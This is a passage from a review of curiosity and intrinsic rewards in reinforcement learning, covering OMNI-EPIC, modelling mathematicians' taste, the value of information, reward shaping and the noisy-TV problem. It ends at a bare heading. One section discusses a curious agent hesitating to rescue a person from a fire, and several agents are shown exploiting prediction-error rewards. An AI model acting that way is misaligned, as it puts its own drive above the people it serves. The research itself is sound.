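In the four-room example, total learning progress gave the agent almost no reason to prefer room 4, with its rule, to room 3, with its random pages. A language model that had read a description of both rooms would probably treat each further random page like another piece of wood. If the description added that every page opens a safe, the model would probably rate the pages differently, which none of the earlier measures can do. But somebody has to supply the description, and a model that saw only one screen from each room would have no basis for comparing them.

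### Letting the model build the world

OMNI's tasks all take place in an environment that somebody else has built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write new environments as computer code. The program keeps an archive of tasks the agent has solved and tasks it has failed, and each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random, finds the ones most similar to it, and shows them to a language model, which proposes a new task that should be interesting and within the agent's reach.
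2. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward, the condition that ends an attempt, and a separate check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on the most similar solved task.
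5. A solved task goes into the archive. If the agent fails, the model can make the task easier or change the reward, and after a limited number of attempts the task enters the archive as a failure.

The language model uses the agent's record of successes and failures to guess what the agent could learn. The program never measures learning progress. In one run, the agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. The agent learned 16 tasks in that run and failed to learn 6, and the check in step 3 rejected only one.

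Faldor and colleagues also ran 200 rounds without training any agents, assuming every task was solvable. The three starting tasks contained nothing that moved, but the program went on to generate moving platforms, levers and games of football with moving obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues tested the role of interest by removing the request for interesting tasks and the check in step 3. The full version produced significantly more varied tasks, measured by how many cells the tasks filled on a map of task descriptions, though they ran each version only three times. It also produced more tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the agent eventually solved, and that a language model found interesting. This count is partly circular, because a language model judges the tasks both when selecting them and when scoring them. Variety is a fairer test, but the earlier methods could already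 produce it. The researchers also asked 50 people whether the robot had succeeded, and the answers agreed with the automatic checks 72.7% of the time, but they did not ask whether the tasks were interesting.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff's preprint addresses this gap by comparing a language model's judgments with choices that people made for their own reasons. The main source is Mathlib, a library of mathematics for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Mathlib contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems. Its contributors mark 3,205 of them as the main results of their files, link others from curated lists such as "100 theorems", and refer to 1,684 by name, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The three groups hardly overlap.

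For each theorem, Gangloff computed 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, how surprising its wording is to a language model, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the longest chain of earlier results on which the theorem rests. The theorem's score is a weighted sum:

I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Here φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on are the features of theorem x, each converted to a percentile within the theorem's branch of mathematics. The weights w come from fitting the score to the theorems that people singled out. For comparison, Gangloff asked Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, to rate from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. Gangloff gave the model each theorem's statement but not its name.

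The measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a theorem people singled out above one they didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
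| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as the full set, which supports the claim that simple formulas miss something. But the full set is still a formula, and it does at least as well as the language model here. On a subset of about 24,000 theorems, Gangloff also gave the model the proofs. The model then roughly matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on the curated lists. Combining the model with the features again gave the best results.

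These accuracies are good but leave a lot of sorting to do. Only about one theorem in 74 is a main result. If an agent proved 74 theorems and one was a main result, a ranking with an AUROC of 0.813 would place about 14 of the others above it on average.

The fitted weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, depend on deep chains of earlier results, and draw on several branches of mathematics. They also favour statements unlike earlier ones, but count against statements whose wording is improbable under a general language model. An agent that sought only improbable text would therefore go against mathematicians' preferences in one respect.

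### How much of the taste is shared

If every mathematician valued different things, "what people find interesting" would not be a usable standard. Gangloff tested this by fitting one set of weights to all three groups of theorems together and comparing it with weights fitted to each group. The share of the signal that survives is

s = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

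For main results this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

These figures mean that people who single out theorems in these three ways agree about nearly all of the part of interestingness that 15 features can capture. Anything the features miss could be shared or entirely personal, so the figures don't show that mathematicians agree about 91–99% of what makes a theorem interesting.

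Giving each branch of mathematics its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, so the study found no sign that algebraists and probabilists value different things in a theorem. Individual mathematicians do differ a little. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in their introductions, and split each author's papers in half. An author's departures from the shared weights were four to six times as consistent between the two halves as between two random sets of papers from the same field.

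The shared weights also work in part outside Mathlib. In a library for Metamath, another proof checker, they predicted which theorems were on a "100 theorems" list almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.769 compared with 0.778). But the shared weights ranked theorems with names such as "commutative law" below average, at 0.416. People evidently name such rules for reasons other than the depth of their proofs.

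### Near misses and new definitions

An agent that explores mathematics would produce many versions of the same theorem and have to choose which one to keep. Gangloff simulated this choice by having a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. Another program proved as many variants as it could. With the trivial variants removed, the features ranked the original theorem first in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the language model and 26% for a random choice.

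Most of that success came from a leak. Some features measured how predictable a statement was from the text before it in the file, and mathematicians had written that text to lead up to the theorem they kept. Without those features, and with the trivial variants included, the real theorem came first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% by chance. Even this small advantage seems to have come from quirks in how the language model wrote variants. When Gangloff fitted the weights without special cases and then tested them on special cases, the real theorem came first only 16% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

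The features can distinguish an important theorem from a routine one, but they can't explain why mathematicians settled on one version of a theorem over another. The language model chose between versions better than chance, but still got most of them wrong.

It was even harder to predict which definitions Mathlib's contributors mark as the main ones (2,735 of about 43,000). The features available at the start predicted these with an AUROC of 0.609, and the language model reached only 0.549. The best predictor was how much later work used a definition, at 0.677. For theorems, by contrast, adding later use to the other features changed the accuracy by at most 0.003. The form of a definition also didn't help predict how much people would use it later.

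People reasonably value a theorem for what it establishes and a definition for what it lets them do next. This is a problem for a program like AM, which mainly produced new concepts. Gangloff suggests that an agent could keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and judge it by the results. The agent would then no longer be relying on anyone's opinion of the definition itself.

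### Does human taste suit a machine?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that a machine may learn nothing from what would teach a person something, because the two learn differently and start from different knowledge. A language model also has no special access to what it is close to understanding, so it has to assess new material from the outside, much as a person would. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that it could tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas that people have never explored.

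OMNI weights tasks by the agent's learning progress as well as by human taste. A task gets little weight unless the agent is making progress on it, which protects the agent from tasks that fascinate people but that it can't learn. But a task that bores people loses 99.9% of its weight, even if it would teach the agent a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues point out that human knowledge can sometimes reveal progress that statistics don't show. An agent that has never peeled an egg shows no learning progress at it, but someone who knows that it can already handle delicate objects might expect it to succeed with more practice. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a language model's judgement could extend well beyond human examples as the archive of discoveries grows. They present this as a question for future research and don't test it in their experiments.

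Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection is serious if the aim is to make the agent as capable as possible, because human interest is then a proxy. It matters less if the agent is supposed to produce theorems that mathematicians will read, because their interest is then part of the goal and the machine's own learning progress is only a proxy.

### The established canon

A standard learned from what people have already praised may favour more of the same. Gangloff found some evidence of this. Even with access to the proofs, the language model clearly beat the features only on curated lists. Gangloff concludes that its advantage came from having learned the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks.

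In another test, Gangloff took Mathlib's lists from four dates in 2024 and 2025 and tried to predict later additions. The language model reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, and the features 0.80 to 0.85. But the additions it ranked highly included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which had already been famous for decades. Predicting that a curator will eventually include such theorems is much easier than predicting which new theorem will become famous.

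Gangloff also collected 1,418 papers posted after the model's release and asked it which results their authors had stated in the introduction. The model scored 0.702 on these papers and 0.674 on older ones, probably because the older papers' files were less complete. This is good evidence that the model wasn't simply remembering papers. It is less reassuring about originality, because people writing new papers mostly share the field's existing taste. Neither test included many results that mathematicians dismissed at first and came to value later, which is where a conservative judge would do the most harm.

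### Agreement and being right

Even if a language model agreed perfectly with mathematicians, the mathematicians could be wrong about what is worth pursuing. Gangloff grants that people with the same education may agree only because they have learned to value the same things. Records such as citations and curricula also reflect things other than interest. Famous authors attract more citations, curricula include theorems that are easy to teach, and many papers cite a technical lemma simply because they need it.

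People who call something interesting are often forecasting that it will be worth further work, and forecasts can fail. This counts against the possible reply that interestingness is only what informed people find interesting. Gangloff's data allow a rough check of such forecasts. Authors choose whether to state a result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem or a lemma. Together, these choices predicted which results within a paper later papers would cite, with an AUROC of 0.625. The features and the language model together reached 0.601, and adding them to the authors' choices raised the AUROC by 0.025. If citations are a fair measure of a result's future, even the people who know the result best are a fairly weak guide to that future.

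Language models don't always agree with people about what is interesting. Gangloff cites a 2025 study by Mishra and colleagues, *A Matter of Interest*, which found that language models did not reliably match people's judgements of which mathematical problems are interesting. Gu and Krenn (2024) found that GPT-4o predicted which research ideas experts would call interesting with an AUROC of about 0.67. A model trained on the experts' ratings scored about 0.64 but was more precise about the very best ideas, the ones a research programme would fund.

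Asking experts directly might help to separate interest from fame and habit. Quaresma and Graziani (2026) surveyed experts about what makes a geometry theorem interesting and reported six qualities: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, beauty, and historical or teaching value. A theorem could do well on some of these and badly on others, and the list gives no way to weigh them against each other.

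Zhang and colleagues don't expect any fixed model of human interest to stay reliable once a program trains to satisfy it. They propose collecting new judgements from people as often as necessary and correcting the model with them. That would keep the model closer to what people think, but people would have to keep supplying judgements for as long as the agent explored.

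## The view that curiosity is only a means

The four views so far all give the agent a standard of interest, though they disagree about where it should come from. On a fifth view, the agent doesn't need one. An agent that has a goal and plans well under uncertainty will investigate whenever the answer is likely to be worth the time and resources needed to find it. It does this for the sake of the goal, so a separate curiosity drive would add nothing and might get in the way.

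### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent can open one of two doors on each visit to a building. The left door always gives a reward of 5. The right door gives either 10 every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks the chance of 10 is 0.3. The agent can find out which by opening the right door once.

The right door pays only 3 on average, so an agent that didn't think ahead would always choose the left one. With ten visits left, that is worth 50. Trying the right door once, and then using whichever door is better, is worth

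0.3 × (10 × 10) + 0.7 × (0 + 9 × 5) = 61.5

The agent expects to lose 2 by trying the right door on the first visit, but it has a 30% chance of gaining an extra 5 on each of the other nine, which is worth 13.5 on average. With three visits left, trying the right door is still slightly better, with an expected total of 16 against 15 for staying with the other door. With two left, it is slightly worse, at 9.5 against 10. On the last visit, the agent can't use anything it learns, so it chooses the door that pays 5 over the right door, which pays 3 on average. The agent therefore investigates only when enough visits remain to make it worthwhile, even though it gets no bonus for investigating.

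The value of information is the extra reward an agent can expect from having the information when it chooses. If somebody told the agent before its ten visits what reward the right door gives, it could expect 65 instead of 61.5, so the information is worth 3.5. With one visit left, it is worth 1.5. The agent should then give up as much as 1.5 in reward to be told, even though opening the door to find out would be a mistake.

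Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of what an agent has already observed as

VOI = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

Here V* is the total reward a perfect planner can expect, s is its physical situation, h is everything it has observed, and h₀ is what it knew at the start. With nine visits left, a planner that had never tried the right door could expect 55. One that had found the 10 could expect 90, so its discovery is worth 35. One that had found nothing could expect 45, so its discovery is worth −10, because it can now expect less than before. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is again 3.5.

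The definition treats the agent's knowledge as part of its situation, so a perfect planner accounts for how its beliefs will change. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat, with a 10% chance that a nearby bush is better. If later meals matter enough to it, the caterpillar checks the bush, and if the bush is empty, it returns to the weed and never leaves again. If it cares mostly about the next meal, it never checks the bush, so it may miss the better food for its whole life even though it planned perfectly given what it knew.

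In the four-room example, such an agent has no reason to enter any of the rooms, because nothing on the screens helps it get a reward. If each page in room 3 opens a safe, a page is worth whatever the agent can expect to take from the safe. This is a sensible way to choose between rooms 3 and 4, but it works only if the agent already has a goal.

### Benefits without the drive

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes the general argument in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people call curiosity: something they enjoy and value for its own sake, the drive by which evolution got useful behaviour out of our ancestors, and the behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and working on it until it is explained. A machine with a difficult goal probably needs the behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the machine will value curiosity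 as people do.

Soares compares curiosity to the drive to survive. A machine can't fetch the coffee if a truck has run it over, so a competent one will discard plans that involve walking in front of trucks, even if it doesn't fear death. He claims only that machines can get the same results without anything like human drives, not that they will certainly lack them.

People, too, sometimes seek information only because it is useful. Someone may read a very dull book because it contains something they need, even though they are more curious about almost anything else. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero got no reward for keeping its queen, but it learned from the results of games to protect it, because losing the queen is usually bad. The comparison isn't perfect, since AlphaZero's search gives a bonus to moves it has seldom tried, but that bonus only guides the search and doesn't change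 what counts as a win.

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern Branwen argues that curiosity is useful only to certain agents in certain environments. The world must contain things the agent can't know in advance, and the agent must be able to remember what it learns, act on it, and live long enough to gain more than it lost by exploring. Animals often meet these conditions, but machines can avoid some exploration by copying what other machines have learned. If ten robots each make one visit to the two doors and share their results, the first should open the right door for the benefit of the group, and the other nine never need to explore.

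Branwen adds that the best way for a large fleet to explore may look like the opposite of curiosity. Each robot could pick one hypothesis about the world, in proportion to its probability, and keep acting on it until the robot succeeded or failed. The fleet would learn from the results even if no robot set out to learn anything. Recordings of people and training in simulation could further reduce the need for exploration. These mechanisms could do much of what curiosity does, although a fleet exploring something dangerous may not have many robots to spare.

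### After the last useful discovery

In the example of the doors, the agent investigates once and then makes nine identical visits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* describes the same pattern on a much larger scale. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of effort into finding better methods. As the search yields less, it spends less time thinking and more time making paperclips by the best method it has found, and it has no reason to find this tedious.

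Human boredom is more selective. People don't want to get bored with breathing, or with changing their minds in response to evidence, but they do want to get bored with playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever, even if the colours change slightly. Yudkowsky suggests that people want novelty at a middle level, between the basic operations that support everything else and the values that make them who they are. By novelty he means something with a learnable part that earlier insights don't cover, which is close to the view that curiosity is seeking to learn.

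He argues that evolution may have given people an appetite for novelty because it made them explore, but that they now value novelty for its own sake, and that this appetite isn't the most efficient way to explore. Any rational agent has to balance trying new things against using what it knows, but it can do so without becoming bored. Aliens without our kind of boredom might spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had ever found.

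A commenter on the essay objects that it may describe Yudkowsky's idea of boredom rather than the human one, since many people happily succeed in the same way year after year. The novelty they want, such as a new car, may be mainly a sign of status. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't give the paperclip machine a reason to keep exploring. Others reply that any efficient agent will look bored while most of its options are untried. It will, but only as long as a better option is likely enough to justify the search.

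A designer who wants an agent to stay curious therefore can't rely on curiosity being useful. The designer could put the agent in a world that keeps changing, where old answers go out of date and the agent has to keep checking them. Otherwise, the designer has to make curiosity part of the goal, which brings back the problem of deciding what to measure.

### Agents that can't plan this well

The two-door problem is easy because there is one question and one way to answer it. In general, a perfect planner has to consider every action, every observation that might follow, and what it would then believe and do. With four actions and ten possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by 40, giving about ten thousand trillion after ten steps. Exact planning is therefore intractable for almost any problem of interest.

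Lidayan and colleagues point out that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms don't account for the value of information by themselves. They interpret novelty bonuses, prediction error and information gain as rough signals of that value, which push a limited agent towards what a perfect planner would do. On this account, the signal in the noisy-TV problem is strong but the information has no value.

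This suggests that a designer should sometimes give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function as

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

The maximum is over all reward functions r the agent could use. The history h is everything that happens to the agent while it learns from r in an environment drawn at random, and F scores that history by the designer's standard. Rewarding the agent directly for F is one option, so the optimal reward does at least as well as that and may do better.

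Singh and colleagues used a grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the agent had to open the box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. They tested 54,000 reward functions and scored each by how much the agent ate. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes was better than doing anything else. The agent opened the empty boxes and had learned the way to them by the time the food arrived.

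Some reward functions made the agent play so much that it didn't stop to eat, although it kept both boxes open even more of the time. The agent was also a simple learner that couldn't anticipate the food. A planner that expected food later would have had a reason to practise even if practice itself earned no reward.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested how the benefit depends on an agent's limits. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm at the end of one of them. Each time it ate, a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The bird couldn't see the worm from a distance or remember which corridors it had just checked. The extra reward for taking an action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place.

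| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions it hasn't taken recently | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be, with no extra reward | 115.3 |

The simulated bird rewarded only for eating worms hardly ever ate one. The best reward gave neglected actions almost seven times as much weight as eating, a ratio few designers would have guessed. But a bird that could track its own uncertainty did better still without any reward for neglected actions.

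In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. The extra reward helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes improved results as much as planning two more moves ahead. It made no difference when the bird could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a separate reward disappears as an agent's limits disappear. If they are right, a drive is useful during most of that process, and Soares describes what happens at the end of it.

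Finding a good reward still takes a lot of computation, and trying 54,000 of them is practical only in a tiny world. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) replaces the search with a second learning process. The agent learns from the sum of the task reward and an intrinsic reward, while the second process continually adjusts the intrinsic reward solely to increase the task reward.

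### A drive that developers may add anyway

A commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligent machine could choose curious behaviour by planning, but asks how it would become superintelligent. A curiosity drive lets a learner improve its models and skills long before it can work out why that is useful. Some safety researchers expect developers to add a curiosity bonus to the reward for this reason, and because such bonuses are simple to program and already help in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

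Researchers who see curiosity as only a means think it is dangerous to make it an objective in its own right. An agent that values a person's safety but is also curious about how people behave in a fire has a reason to hesitate before rescuing them. An agent whose only objective is to save the person would still look for every way out of the house, because that would help with the rescue.

One suggestion, similar to Barto and Şimşek's developmental and mature phases, is to switch the drive off once the agent can reason about what it needs to know. This may work, but switching off a reward doesn't immediately remove its effects. In one of their playroom experiments, the agent kept attaching a high value to certain actions long after the intrinsic reward for them had disappeared.

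### Keeping a bonus from changing the task

In the more ordinary version of this problem, described in the first section, a lasting bonus draws the agent away from its task. In a simplified version of the playroom, Barto and Şimşek found that the agent succeeded fewer times when a reward for surprise was given more weight. A reward for improving its skill at turning on music helped early in training but distracted the agent later. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) also describe curious agents doing worse than agents with only the task's reward in tasks that need little exploration.

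*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that reducing the bonus until the bad behaviour stops may also remove the benefit, and in general doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, does give a guarantee. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state, and the agent's bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

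F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by leaving. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best.

This would fix the problem in the first section, where an agent could stay in a corner and collect intrinsic reward forever. Suppose the corner has a potential of 1 instead, and the starting state has a potential of 0. With γ at 0.99, moving directly from the start to the corner gives a reward of 0.99, and each further step there gives −0.01. The discounted penalties add up to −0.99, so the total reward for entering the corner and staying forever is zero.

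Curiosity doesn't fit this formula directly, because a novelty bonus depends on the agent's whole history and not just on where it is. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by letting the agent collect its bonuses during an episode, then subtracting them all at the last step. In two small grid worlds, this prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

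The method worked less well in a harder environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, along with a method that subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay and another that steadily reduces the bonus's weight to zero. None did better than uncorrected Random Network Distillation. Discounting may be part of the reason, because a later penalty has to be larger to cancel a bonus. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps later has to be about 23,000 times as large as the bonus. The method with the falling weight has a different weakness, since the weight can reach zero before the agent has found what it was looking for.

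Their own method estimates each action's value for the task and the bonus it will bring. It changes the bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse, and only by enough to prevent that. The method improved on Random Network Distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the bonus can continue throughout training. But the proof assumes exact values, and a program has only estimates, which are likely to be poor in places it has hardly explored.

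Lidayan and colleagues apply potentials to what the agent knows. For example, the potential could be the number of different states the agent has visited, which rewards it for each new one. They prove that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, no policy that maximises the combined reward in the long run can be worse at the task. Once the potential stops rising, the bonus becomes a small penalty that is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent watching a noisy television would accumulate prediction error forever, so a designer who used total prediction error as the potential would have to cap it.

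Constrained methods instead adjust the weight on the bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that adding a bonus can be a way to maximise the task's reward subject to a minimum amount of exploration. Chen and colleagues use a constraint to tune the weight automatically rather than by hand, so that the bonus grows when the task requires exploration and shrinks when it doesn't. Forbes and colleagues note that this approach has no proof that the best policies stay the same when the bonus is added.

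All these methods protect the best policy for one task. Barto and Şimşek argue that a single task is the wrong test, because intrinsic rewards are supposed to build skills that an agent can use in many later tasks. An agent with other tasks ahead of it might benefit from continuing to play with the light switch after it has learned to make the monkey cry. A perfect planner might do the same if the designer had included those tasks in its goal, just as opening a door is worthwhile over ten visits but not over one.

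## Can the measure tell learnable structure from noise?

An agent that seeks information only to reach a goal has no reason to watch a noisy television, because nothing on the screen would change what it does. Adding a reward for curiosity removes that protection, so the designer has to find another way to keep the agent away from noise.

### Two sources of the same error

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* defines the problem by splitting the agent's next observation into two parts:

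o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

Here g is the part that the new state s′ and the action a determine, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. If the noise averages zero and the agent predicts ô, the expected squared error is

E‖o′ − ô‖² = ‖g(s′, a) − ô‖² + E‖ε‖²

A reward for prediction error is the sum of the learnable error, ‖g(s′, a) − ô‖², which shrinks as the agent learns, and the noise floor, E‖ε‖², which never shrinks. In the four-room example, a screen of coin tosses in room 2 and an unseen page in room 3 both give a squared error of 5, but the error is all noise floor in room 2 and all learnable in room 3.

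Noise that is the same everywhere does not distort an agent's choices, because it raises the reward for every action by the same amount. A camera that adds equal static to every picture has this effect. Noise becomes a problem when the agent can get more of it by going to a particular place or taking a particular action. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on in one part of the environment from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control.

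The remote control is harder to deal with, because the agent no longer has to stay in one place to be distracted. The remote can also defeat the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, whose features are trained to predict the agent's last action. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with that prediction, but a screen that changes only when the agent presses a button does, so training encourages the module to keep the noise.

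In 2018, Burda and colleagues built this trap in a maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training.

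They had not noticed the problem in their game experiments, but it can arise in a game that nobody modified to cause it. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and comes back. An agent using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite as it went.

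### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Most repairs have the same form:

r = e − b

where e is the world model's current error and b is an estimate of the error that would remain however much the agent learned. If b were exactly right, the reward would on average equal the learnable error. The methods differ in how they estimate b.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues had the world model predict a variance v for each number in the observation, as well as the number itself. If μ is the predicted value, the model trains to reduce

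(o′ − μ)² / v + λ log v

A larger variance v reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the logarithm keeps the model from assigning high variance to everything. The intrinsic reward is the squared error minus η times the sum of the variances, where η is a weight. When λ is 1, the best v is the average squared error. For a coin toss, that is 0.25, the same as the actual squared error, so the reward is zero when η is also 1.

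One test used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and gave agents an otherwise useless action that filled about half of their next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for plain prediction error and agents using Random Network Distillation explored far less when this action was available. The agent that predicted variance was almost unaffected.

The result depended heavily on λ. Adding the noise reduced the number of new states the agent visited from 100 to 92 with λ at 0.1, and from 85 to 5 with λ at 1. Setting λ to 0.1 makes the best v ten times the average squared error, so the agent is very quick to dismiss things as noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also set negative rewards to zero in MiniGrid, to compensate for variances that were too high. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a λ of 1 worked well. Someone therefore has to adjust the method to each environment, which is a problem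 if the agent is supposed to explore an unknown one.

In *Bank Heist*, predicting variance freed the agent from the trap. A version that predicted pixels learned that the police would leave it alone if it robbed no banks. Two of that version's five runs then explored extremely well, two explored well, and one stopped exploring.

Rewarding disagreement among several world models avoids estimating the noise floor, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found it wasn't reliable either. It worked in MiniGrid but failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the noisy action replaced the screen with a random photograph. They suggest that the method fails when the trap contains very many different observations.

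Disagreement did better in more recent experiments. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, trained agents on three MiniGrid tasks with noise that the agents could trigger. Agents without a group of world models fell to near-zero success, while two that used disagreement kept solving the tasks. One of those two used the reward proposed in *CIG*, which subtracts the disagreement that earlier steps of the same planned route would already have resolved. Both agents planned with an internal simulation, which may have helped, since Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agents did not plan.

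### Comparing the model with its past self

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method introduced in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, does not estimate the noise floor at all. It compares the current error with the error the agent would have made before its latest round of training:

1. The agent acts, and the program records the logarithm of the world model's mean squared error.
2. The program keeps the most recent of these errors in a queue, along with the observation and action that led to each.
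3. Every so often, the program trains the world model on everything the agent has observed. It also trains a second network to predict the errors in the queue, which came from the world model before this update.
4. The reward for each new observation is the old error, as predicted by the second network, minus the current model's actual error.

For coin tosses, the old and new errors both equal the noise floor, so they cancel. When the agent is learning something, the old error is larger than the new one. If the squared error has fallen from 4 to 1, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 gives the same reward, because the logarithm measures proportional improvement.

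A first test used pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The predicted-variance method took about 400 steps and gave the random pairs more reward for a while. No agent chose anything in this test, so it measures only how quickly the reward settles.

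Another test used a three-dimensional maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall showed random pixels, in another the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood still, and a third had no noise. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,348 places across the three versions, about 95 more than the next-best method. They visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and about 1,269 without noise, a figure inferred from the average. There is no obvious reason for noise to help, so the 95-place lead may be partly due to chance.

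In a third test, the agent controlled a car in a valley. It could also freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent reached, averaged over five runs. EDT and EME are methods that reward observations that are far from earlier ones.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
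| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring's score fell the least when noise was added, but four other methods scored higher without noise. Its lead over disagreement is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs, which was 14.6 points. Predicted variance did badly even without noise, so the television may explain little of its low score with noise.

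In Atari games with an added noise button, the method had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise reduced its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders*, while EME, the best method there without noise, lost its entire score. The method also began scoring in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for Random Network Distillation. These results are good evidence that the method resists a conspicuous noise button. But the button has no use in any of the games, and the random photographs are unrelated to the rest of the screen, so an agent should give up on them unusually easily.

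### What the link to information gain assumes

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* describes the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that more reward indicates more information. The theorem behind this says that

r ≥ IG / c

where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant, equal to half the number of observations in the simplest case. It assumes that noise is independent and follows a bell curve. It also assumes that the probability of the data under each possible model depends only on that model's mean squared error, and that the learner ends up with a model that fits at least as well as the average under its new beliefs. The reward is zero if the information gain is zero, and the reverse also holds under one further condition.

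A lower bound is weaker than the description suggests, because a larger reward doesn't have to mean a larger information gain. Suppose that after 200 observations a learner has settled on the right one of two equally likely models, and the wrong one had 100 times its squared error. The learner has gained 1 bit, and the reward is ½ log 100, or 2.3. If it had instead started with four equally likely models, and each wrong one had only twice the squared error of the right one, it would have gained 2 bits, but the reward would be ¾ log 2, or 0.5.

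The theorem also averages the old error over all the models the learner considered possible, whereas the program averages the recent errors of its one previous model. So the theory explains why the reward should disappear when there is nothing to learn, as solving the noisy-TV problem requires. It gives much less reason to think that the reward ranks learnable things by how much they would teach the agent.

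### Learning where the floor is

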